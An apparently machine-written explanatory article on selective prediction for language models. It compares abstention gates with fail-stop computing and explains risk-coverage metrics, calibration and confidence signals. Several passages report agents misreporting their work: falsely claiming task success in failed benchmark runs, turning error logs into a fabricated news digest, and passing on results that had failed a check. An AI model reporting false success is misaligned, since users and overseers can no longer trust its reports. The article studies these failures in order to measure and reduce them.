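# Selective prediction and abstention: turning silent model errors into explicit stops

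## What fail-stop means, and how far abstention achieves it

Selective prediction is a machine learning method for withholding a model's output when that output looks unreliable. A program that sorts medical scans, for example, might label the clear ones and leave the doubtful ones to a radiologist. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the "reject option" of Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading off wrong classifications against refusals to classify.

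Language models have given the method a new use, because of the way they go wrong. A model that gets a refund amount wrong will usually return it in a polite sentence or a valid database entry, just as it would return the right amount, and the software around the model carries on. That is a *silent failure*: a wrong output in the same form as a right one. Selective prediction replaces some of these outputs with an *abstention*, an explicit refusal that a program can read and act on. (Older engineering texts can confuse a reader here. Avizienis and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the opposite.)

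Forty years ago, engineers of fault-tolerant computers also wanted their hardware to stop explicitly rather than produce silent errors. They called this *fail-stop*, a term whose definition is stricter than it sounds.

### A processor that halts before it does harm

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a method for designing fault-tolerant systems on an idealised computer that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, broke the definition into three properties. "Halt on failure" means the processor halts instead of making a wrong change of state that other processors could see. "Failure status" means any other processor can detect the halt. "Stable storage" means part of the processor's memory survives every failure and stays readable to the others.

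Suppose a machine that runs a payroll breaks at employee 400. If it is fail-stop, it halts instead of issuing a payment with a wrong figure. A second machine detects the halt, reads in stable storage that 399 payments have gone out, and continues from there. If it couldn't detect the halt, it wouldn't take over, and without the stored record it might pay 399 people twice.

Real processors do not work like this, and Schneider thought most were not even good approximations. The ideal cannot be built, because enough failures can disable all the error detection in any finite amount of hardware. Schneider instead proposed a *k-fail-stop processor*, which behaves like the ideal unless more than k of its components fail. For k = 1, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of the stable storage. Whenever the program writes to storage, the storage processors compare the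 requests from the two processors running it. If the requests match, the write goes ahead. If they differ, or only one arrives, the storage processors set the variable "failed" to true, stop accepting writes, and order the program's processors to halt. Any other machine can learn of the halt by reading that variable.

The comparison takes place before the write, so one faulty processor cannot put a wrong value into storage. The scheme depends on the two processors failing independently, because if both ask for the same wrong write, the storage processors will perform it. It also needs synchronised clocks and messages that arrive within a known time. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, point out that nobody can implement the fail-stop model in an asynchronous system, where messages may take arbitrarily long.

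Fail-stop behavior is useful mostly because a system needs less redundancy to survive a known stop than an arbitrary wrong value. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives the number of copies a service needs to tolerate t faulty machines. If the machines are fail-stop, t + 1 copies are enough (four for three failures), because every output that appears is correct and the service can use any copy still running. If failures can be *Byzantine*, meaning that a faulty machine may do anything, the service needs at least 2t + 1 copies (seven for three failures) and a majority vote.

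Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, compares the systems of his day with John von Neumann's early model of reliable machines made from unreliable parts. Von Neumann's model needed 20,000-fold redundancy to run for a century between failures, whereas the later systems reached very high availability with two of everything. Gray attributed the difference mainly to modularity, though von Neumann's parts were also worse. These later systems consist of modules that keep their failures from spreading, and each module is *fail-fast*, meaning that it either works properly or stops. Gray wanted software to be fail-fast too. A fail-fast process checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and if it finds an error it signals failure and stops.

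### Errors that come out as prose

A language model has no built-in check of this kind. It generates a continuation of whatever text it receives, and nothing in that process halts because the content is false. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore classifies honest mistakes as Byzantine faults, which are harder to tolerate than fail-stop faults. An agent that follows its protocol but sends wrong information, through hallucination or limited ability, is Byzantine because the other agents cannot distinguish it from a malicious one.

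*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a personal-assistant agent run by Wu, an independent researcher. The agent is software in which language models carry out scheduled jobs, call tools and send the results to a person. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Most of the causes would be familiar to anyone who has run servers, such as an error message lost between two programs or a job that nobody had scheduled. In four incidents, though, the system turned an internal error into coherent, false text and delivered it, which Wu calls *fail-plausible* behavior.

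One of the four began in a nightly job that ran a language model over about 290 notes and then had a model combine the partial results into a digest for the user. One night, some scraped text contained a broken Unicode code. The function that packs text into a request crashed partway through, and the request went out cut short. The receiving program rejected it with HTTP error 400 (bad request).

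Up to this point, a component had received bad input, refused it and signalled the refusal, much as Gray would have wanted. But the job's logging function printed its diagnostics to the stream the next step read its data from, so the cache filled with error strings about bad JSON instead of findings from the notes. The model at the combining step had been prompted to look for signals across different fields, and it turned these strings into a confident analysis of an invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received it as an ordinary digest. Of the repairs that followed, Wu gives most credit to a redirection operator that sent the diagnostics to a separate error stream.

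The study is good evidence that this happens, but weak evidence of how often. It covers one system, and Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped run it, classified the incidents without independent annotators. Wu reports that a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures while thousands of tests kept passing, but the collection excludes any fault that the tests caught. In one of the four fail-plausible incidents, a crude fallback script produced the plausible text after the call to the model had failed, so conventional software can fail this way too.

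In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that scores an agent by the final state of a database. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 1,730 of the runs failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's last message claimed success. In 44%, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

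False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani takes this as a hint that independent verification helps, but acknowledges that the cause can't be established from one such domain. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures, but this counts only agents that ended with an explicit report of success or failure, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

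So agents do stop of their own accord, some of the time. A gate is an attempt to make the stopping systematic.

### The selective predictor and its four outcomes

A *selective predictor* is a model together with a rule that accepts its output or abstains. In the usual notation, which *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) also follows, the model is a function f and the rule is a function g that equals 1 for "accept" and 0 for "abstain". In practice the rule compares a number with a threshold. A *confidence signal* κ assigns each input x a score, meant to be higher when the model's output is more likely to be correct, and then

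g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ τ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise,

where τ is the threshold. The *gate* is the point in the pipeline where this comparison takes place. The definition leaves open where κ comes from and who chooses τ.

An output is either correct or wrong, and the gate either accepts or stops it, so there are four outcomes. In this invented example, the model is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs.

| | Accepted | Stopped | Total |
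|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 720 (delivered answers) | 80 (false stops) | 800 |
| Wrong output | 60 (silent failures) | 140 (converted failures) | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The gate turns 140 of the 200 errors, all of which would otherwise have been silent, into explicit stops. It also causes 80 *false stops*, which are abstentions on correct outputs.

In the table, *coverage*, the share of inputs that get an output, is 780/1,000, or 78%. *Selective risk*, the error rate among accepted outputs, is 60/780, or about 7.7%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage generally as φ = P(g(x) = 1) and selective risk as R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where y is the true answer and ℓ is a loss function. If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. On a finite test set,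 both are calculated by counting, as in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026).

The error rate depends on whether it is measured over answered cases or all cases. Each answer from this system has a 7.7% chance of being wrong, which is the selective risk. Of the day's 1,000 cases, 60 are expected to go wrong unnoticed, or 6%, which is coverage multiplied by selective risk. It is easy to quote the 6% figure where the 7.7% figure applies.

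A gate can also reduce silent failures without making the outputs it lets through any more reliable. Suppose a gate abstains on 22% of inputs at random. On average it lets through 624 correct outputs and 156 wrong ones. Silent failures fall from 200 to 156 only because the system answers fewer inputs, and the selective risk is still 20%. The risk in the table fell because of *discrimination*, the tendency of the signal to score correct outputs above wrong ones. A risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves, shows how well a signal discriminates.

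Avizienis and colleagues note that any mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail in two ways: it can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports both errors in experiments where a language model judged runs involving software tools that return normal-looking but wrong results. Even when given the results of a consistency check, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones.

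Gray defined reliability as "not doing the wrong thing" and availability as doing the right thing in time. By these definitions, the gate in the table made the system more reliable but less available. Wrong deliveries fell from 200 to 60, but correct deliveries also fell, from 800 to 720.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Abstention achieves halt on failure, one of the properties of a fail-stop processor, only probabilistically. Schlichting and Schneider also claimed only that real processors could behave this way "with high probability", but Schneider's construction halts in time if at most k components fail, a condition that an engineer can reason about. A gate stops a wrong output only if that output happens to score below τ, and no amount of spare hardware can ensure that it does.

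*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that models can hallucinate with high certainty on questions they are able to answer correctly. The later *HACK* (2025) separates these errors from those caused by a lack of knowledge. It confirms that a model consistently answers a question correctly under direct prompts, then tests whether other prompts with the same meaning can produce a false answer. If a system uses the model's own certainty to decide when to abstain, such an error can pass any threshold low enough to keep the system useful.

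Running the model twice and comparing the outputs does not restore the guarantee either, because the comparison misses any error that both runs share. Schneider's two processors expose a fault because they fail independently, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that some hallucinations recur across different settings.

A fail-stop processor stays down after a failure until someone repairs it, so it has to catch a lasting fault only once, whereas a selective predictor can abstain on one input and answer the next. Abstaining per input is convenient when the trouble is one odd input, but much less so when the fault persists. Suppose a broken data feed spoils ten inputs in a row, and the gate catches each error with the 70% probability implied by the table. If the catches are independent, the chance of stopping all ten errors is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

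The redundancy that made fail-stop attractive, in which t + 1 components tolerate t failures, assumes that every accepted output is correct. A pipeline that sends a question to a second model whenever the first abstains, and accepts whichever answer it gets, makes the same assumption, but one in thirteen accepted outputs in the table is wrong.

Failure status is easier to achieve, but a gate does not supply it automatically. A refusal in ordinary prose is hard for a program to detect. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs with two sets of text patterns, one for claims of success and one for admissions of failure. About a fifth of the messages matched both sets or neither, and downstream software that relied on such patterns would be unable to classify those messages.

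Warning the model does not reliably stop it from reporting a bad result either. In the experiments of *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents that received a plain warning that a result had failed its check still reported that result in 64.4% of runs. They had noticed the warning, since their stated confidence dropped and many of them mentioned it. The outcome depended far less on the model when the harness, the ordinary code that runs the agent's tool calls, decided what to do with the failed result. In Wu's fabricated crisis, likewise, the error code was machine-readable until it entered the data stream, where only a language model was left to interpret it. An abstention therefore needs its own field or status code, and the receiving code has to branch on it.

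A threshold on a confidence score contributes nothing to stable storage. Schneider's processors compare their results before each write, so a halt leaves no wrong value behind. A gate on an agent's final answer comes after the agent has acted, so abstaining there does not recall an email or reverse a payment. Stable storage also requires a record from which somebody else can continue, which the builder has to supply. Here abstention has a small advantage over a crash, because the doubtful output still exists. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, suggests keeping a rejected prediction as a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can handle separately.

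Avizienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if, "to an acceptable extent", its failures are only halting failures. The gate in the table turns 70% of the model's errors into halts and leaves the other 30% silent. A higher threshold would stop some of the remaining 60 errors, but also some of the 720 correct answers. To stop every error, the threshold would have to exceed the confidence of the most confident error in the set, which may leave few answers to deliver. Whether 60 silent failures and 80 false stops are better than 200 silent failures depends on how much harm a silent failure does compared with a false stop.

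## Measuring what a gate buys: the risk–coverage curve

The table of 1,000 cases shows a gate at one threshold, with 78% coverage and a selective risk of 7.7%. Another threshold would give a different pair of numbers. The risk–coverage curve plots the pairs for all thresholds, which an engineer needs to see when choosing a threshold or choosing between two confidence signals.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper on noise-free selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this early theory assumed clean data and a learner able to represent the true rule. Under those conditions, a selective classifier can approach the ideal curve as it gets more data. Real systems meet neither condition, so it is useful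 to measure how far they fall short of the ideal curve and to identify the causes.

### Drawing the curve

We sort the model's outputs on a test set with known answers from most to least confident. We then lower the threshold one output at a time, recording the coverage and the selective risk after each step. Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct.

| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Errors accepted so far | Selective risk |
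|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | correct | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| 8 | correct | 80% | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The curve always ends at the model's plain error rate, here 0.4, because the gate stops nothing at full coverage. Risk usually rises with coverage, but not at every step. Between 40% and 60% coverage it falls from 0.25 to 0.17 because the two newly accepted answers are both correct. For this gate, 60% coverage is therefore a better setting than 40%, since it gives more answers with a lower error rate.

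AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is computed from the same ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The error at rank 4 has three correct answers above it, the error at rank 7 has five, and the last two errors have six each. So 20 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

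### The best any ranking could do

A perfect ranking would put all six correct answers first. Selective risk would then stay at zero up to 60% coverage, and only after that would the gate have to let errors through. The same reasoning works for any model. If a is its accuracy with no gate at all, then selective accuracy (1 minus selective risk) at coverage c is at most

- 1, if c ≤ a
- a/c, if c > a.

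In the second case the accepted set contains every correct output, and these make up a/c of the set. Rabanser and Papernot call this the perfect-ordering upper bound, and the distance from it the *selective classification gap*, Δ(c).

At 60% coverage, the gap in the ten-answer example is 1/6. At 80% it is zero, because both the actual ranking and the perfect one have accepted six correct answers and two wrong ones. In the 1,000-case table, the model is right 80% of the time and the gate's coverage is 78%, so a perfect ranking would have avoided all 60 silent failures.

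The bound also means that, with any confidence signal, a model with accuracy a can keep selective risk at or below r only if coverage is at most a/(1 − r). For a model with 80% accuracy and a 1% risk limit, maximum coverage is 80.8%. A business that needs 95% coverage at that risk limit needs a more accurate model, because a better gate can't raise coverage past 80.8%.

### One number for the whole curve

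Researchers who compare many signals on several datasets want a single number for each curve. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all coverage levels. Lower is better. For the ten answers, AURC is the mean of the last column, about 0.189. A perfect ranking of the same answers would score 0.113, and a random ranking would average 0.4.

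AURC, which is 0.113 here, depends on both how often the model is right and how well the signal sorts its outputs. *Excess AURC* is meant to remove the first factor by subtracting the AURC of the perfect ranking. This leaves 0.076, which is also the average of the gap Δ(c) over coverage. But excess AURC still depends on the model's accuracy, a. On a large test set, a signal that ranks at random has an excess AURC of −a ln a (the random ranking's constant risk, 1 − a, less the area under the perfect curve). That is 0.31 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.095 for one with 90%, so the second signal looks about three times better even though both are useless.

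AUROC doesn't account for accuracy, and it is 0.5 for both of those signals. But a system that is wrong 40% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is wrong 5% of the time, though they would make very different products.

A second problem with AURC is that it gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Such an error enters the average when the accepted set is small, so it makes up a large share of that set, and it still counts at every later step. In the ten-answer example, the error at rank 4 accounts for 0.110 of the 0.189. The imbalance grows with the size of the test set, and among 1,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle.

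AURC can therefore improve when the ranking gets worse. Reordering the ten answers as four correct, one wrong, one correct, three wrong, one correct lowers AUROC from 20/24 to 19/24, but it also lowers AURC from 0.189 to 0.187, which counts as an improvement. Traub and colleagues found a starker case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, yet its AURC was worse than the other method's. They trace the result to a handful of high-confidence errors out of 446. The images behind such errors were mostly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so anyone who computes AURC should look at the top few errors by hand before trusting the number.

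Their replacement is AUGRC, the area under the *generalised* risk–coverage curve. Generalised risk counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, like the 6% figure from the 1,000-case table. Averaged over coverage, it gives the mean rate of silent failures, and it has a simple relation to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The second term is the score a perfect ranking would get, and the first is the amount that misordering adds. For the ten answers, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. (Averaging the ten steps directly gives 0.14, because the formula corresponds to joining the points with straight lines.) The reordered answers get 0.13, so the worse ranking has a worse AUGRC. The choice of metric also matters in practice. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence signals on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five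 of the six.

AURC's harsh penalty for confident errors can be useful when a system is meant to answer only its surest 10% of questions, because its reliability then depends on how rare those errors are. AUGRC gives them little weight. A gate that accepts 5% of cases and gets half of those wrong has a selective risk of 50% but a generalised risk of only 2.5%. All of these areas also average over levels of coverage at which nobody would run the system. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant part of the range, and they keep selective risk as the right measure at a fixed threshold. For a particular deployment, selective risk at the intended coverage is more informative than any area. The areas are for choosing between methods before anyone knows the coverage.

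### Comparing systems at matched coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to show how ordinary scores mislead. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but the second answers 72% correctly, against 4.95% for the first. Neither comparison shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only its most confident 5%.

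Selective risks should be compared at the same coverage, with each system's threshold set separately to reach it. A shared threshold doesn't ensure equal coverage, because a cut-off of 0.9 may accept nearly every answer under one signal and very few under another. The comparison should use the coverage at which the system will run, because risk–coverage curves can cross. At 40% coverage, the reordered ten answers have a selective risk of 0, compared with 0.25 for the original order. At 80% coverage, the reordered answers have a risk of 0.375, while the original order remains at 0.25.

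With coverage matched, a lower risk can come from only two places. Either the system answers better, or it withholds a larger share of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues write this as an exact identity:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers the method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of abstentions on questions the starting model got wrong. A plain gate changes no answers, so its G_ans is zero. In the 1,000-case table, r₀ is 0.2, c is 0.78 and G_dis is 140/220, or 0.636. The formula gives 0.256 − 0.179, matching the earlier 7.7%.

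Zhang and colleagues used the identity to examine TruthRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to decline questions it would get wrong. They compared it with a gate on the same starting model, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL had lower risk on average. When the gate used a weak confidence signal, 59% of its abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with 84% of TruthRL's. With a strong signal, the gate reached 85%, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers, a net gain equal to about 5% of the questions it answered.

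They then trained the same models for accuracy alone and put a gate outside them. The gated models had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 matched comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The margin is thin and the models are small, but the gate also has a practical advantage, because changing its threshold gives a whole risk–coverage curve, while a model trained to abstain gives a single point. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings.

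### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot split the distance between a real curve and the perfect-ordering bound into five terms. With high probability, the gap measured on n test cases satisfies

Δ̂(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

| Term | Source of the shortfall | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_Bayes | Label noise: the input does not settle the answer, so even the best possible predictor misses some accepted cases | Repeated labels, cleaner data |
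| ε_approx | Model limits: the model errs on accepted cases that a better predictor would get right | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
| ε_rank | Ranking error: the signal accepts harder cases and leaves easier ones out | A signal that reorders the outputs |
| ε_stat | Finite samples: the test set is too small to fix the curve precisely | More validation data |
| ε_misc | Training that stops short of the optimum, or live data that differ from the training data | Better optimisation, adaptation to the new data |

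The first and third terms are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has the same 60% chance of being right on every question, because the questions are ambiguous and no predictor could do better. No question is easier than any other, so the confidence signal cannot misorder them and the ranking error is zero. The gap at 60% coverage is still 40 points, because the bound assumes a ranking made with knowledge of which answers are right. A better confidence signal would not narrow this gap.

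Let η(x) be the model's probability of being correct on input x. The ranking term is the average of η over the share c of inputs with the highest η, minus its average over the share c that the gate accepts. It measures only the accuracy lost because the gate accepts inputs other than those the model is most likely to get right.

The sampling term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labelled cases. In the 1,000-case table, the selective risk of 7.7% comes from 60 errors among 780 accepted outputs, so its standard error is about one percentage point. Choosing the threshold adds more noise. An engineer who uses m examples to set a threshold for coverage c should expect to miss that coverage by about √(c(1 − c)/m), which is about two points for 78% coverage and 500 examples. Two signals whose curves differ by less than this noise on a small test set are effectively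 tied.

The formula is an upper bound, so the five terms need not add up to the gap. They also interact; for example, a more capable model often ranks its outputs better. The split works best as a checklist for deciding what to try next.

Rabanser and Papernot's main experiments use synthetic data and images, but they include a preliminary test on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 3, a family of open language models. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters cut excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They attribute the drop to capacity. The arithmetic supports them, but it also suggests that the larger model improved by answering more questions correctly, while its confidence was no better at picking out the wrong answers. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 59.6% to 74.5%, which alone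 would lower the excess AURC of a random signal from 0.308 to 0.219. The smaller model's excess was 35% of the random signal's, and the larger model's was 37%. On ARC-Challenge, both were at about 35%.

To study label noise, they divided the MMLU questions by how much people and language models agreed on them. The 4-billion-parameter model had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Some of this large difference probably comes from the model's limits rather than label noise, because agreement also separates easy questions from hard ones.

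### Why calibration leaves the curve unchanged

Teams that find their model overconfident often calibrate its scores, expecting a better gate. A signal is calibrated if, for every score t, a fraction t of the outputs with that score are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups outputs into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size.

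If the ten answers have scores from 0.99 down to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, the scores indicate near certainty on every answer, but only six of the ten are correct. The top five have a mean score of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the bottom five have a mean score of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.4. With these two bins, ECE is 0.345, which indicates very poor calibration.

Replacing each score s with 8s − 6.96 gives scores from 0.96 down to 0.24, with a mean of 0.80 in the top half and 0.40 in the bottom half, so ECE is zero. The order of the answers doesn't change, so at any coverage the gate accepts the same answers, including the same errors. Selective risk at every coverage is therefore unchanged, as are AUROC, AURC and AUGRC. The gate needs only a new threshold, which for accepting six answers is 0.56 instead of 0.94.

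The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling. A calibrated score can be read as a probability, which is valuable when somebody has to weigh that probability against the consequences of an error, but calibration is a separate property from discrimination. A signal that scored all ten answers 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration methods that are not strictly increasing can make the gate worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every output in a bin the same score. If it assigned 0.8 to the top five answers and 0.4 to the bottom five, the gate could accept five answers or ten, but to accept six it would have to pick one of the bottom five at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason. They also advise against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which reorder outputs by adjusting scores class by class,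 and cite results in which the new order was consistently worse.

*Temperature scaling*, the most widely used method, divides a classifier's raw scores by one constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This can change the ranking of inputs when there are three or more labels, but not when there are two, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, two inputs have top probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such reversals require finely balanced scores, so the effect on the curve is usually small.

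Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports results consistent with this for a small image network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.008 but reduced the area between the curve and its bound only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced that area to 0.065. The ensemble can reorder outputs because disagreement among the networks provides new information. An input on which they disagree is ranked lower, even if any one of them was confident. In the Gemma test, too, temperature scaling lowered ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies narrowed it.

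Ensembles multiply the compute needed to run a model, so it is worth checking first whether there is any ranking error to remove. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the model learns, and a small additional network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its output is correct. The small network can also be used for this check. If it predicts the model's errors better than the model's own confidence does, the current ranking can be improved. Rabanser and Papernot compare the two predictors by squared error, which also rewards better calibration, so for a gate it is safer to compare their AUROC on held-out data.

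## Choosing a confidence signal for a single model call

A gate needs a signal that ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. Six kinds are common for a single call to a language model. Some require only the text of the answer, others require the probabilities the model assigned to it, and one requires the model's internal states, which an API provider may not expose.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared four of the six on the same 10,705 questions. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model, answered 81% of them correctly. Nearly all the questions were from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase from a passage supplied with the question.

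### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cheapest signal combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For a prompt x and an answer of N tokens y₁ … y_N, the average log-probability is

s = (1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

and exp(s) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This takes no extra call, but the provider has to return a probability for each token.

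Some systems multiply the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms, and the two methods can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer has three tokens at 0.90 each and another has twenty at 0.95 each. The short answer ranks first by product (0.73 against 0.36), but the long one ranks first by geometric mean (0.95 against 0.90). Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, computed the product for six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, and underconfident on tool calls and summaries, which have many tokens. A gate with one threshold for all three tasks would tend to stop the long outputs because of their length.

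The engineer also has to decide which tokens to include in the score. In the SQuAD experiment, the model returned a JSON object containing a short answer and a sentence of explanation. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when taken over the short answer, but only 0.64 when taken over the whole output. Four-fifths of the output tokens were explanation or JSON syntax, and the probability of a closing brace has little to do with whether the answer is right. For models that reason before they answer, Zhang and colleagues average over the final answer alone. The reasoning still affects the score, since the probability of each answer token depends on all the text before it.

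Even when computed over the right tokens, the signal measures how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is correct. A popular misconception can score high, and a correct answer with several natural phrasings has its probability split among them, so each phrasing scores lower.

### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest signal to request is *stated confidence*, a number the model writes as part of its output, so it works through any API. Alves and Vermeersch added a field for the probability that the answer was correct. This probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.57, which is close to chance. The extra field changed what the model wrote, so they graded the answers produced with it separately, and 80% were correct.

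Larger models do slightly better. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a more elaborate procedure on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The model lists the pieces of information it needs for an answer and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and the system answers only if the mean rating reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, average coverage was 87.6% and selective risk was 10.3%. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and forced an answer had a risk of 13.1%, and the procedure reduced risk for all eleven models.

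The ratings still separated correct answers from wrong ones only weakly. Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as lost value, meaning the system withheld a correct answer. A perfect ranking of the forced answers would have had a selective risk below 1% at the same coverage. The threshold also gave only coarse control over coverage. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, but raising it to 0.9 lowered coverage by another six points. The procedure takes three calls per question instead of one.

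A second way of asking avoids written numbers. The system shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the model's raw scores ℓ for the next token being "True" or "False":

P(True) = exp(ℓ_True) / (exp(ℓ_True) + exp(ℓ_False))

If the raw scores for "True" and "False" are 2.0 and 0.5, P(True) is 0.82. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so it allows a finer threshold than a number the model writes out. The method requires one short extra call and access to token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022.

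Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, examined when this extra call is worth making. Five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model scored every option by its average log-probability instead of writing an answer, and the highest-scoring option became its answer. The same model then judged that answer. Phalod used AUROC to compare P(True) with two signals from the option scoring, one based on the average log-probability and the other on the sum.

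| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

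On ARC-Challenge, self-verification worked much better than the average log-probability for the first three models. With Qwen 7B, the share of questions the gate could answer at a 10% error rate rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model gained little or nothing, but both chose the right answer only 28% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options, so their results are poor evidence about self-verification by a model that can do the task.

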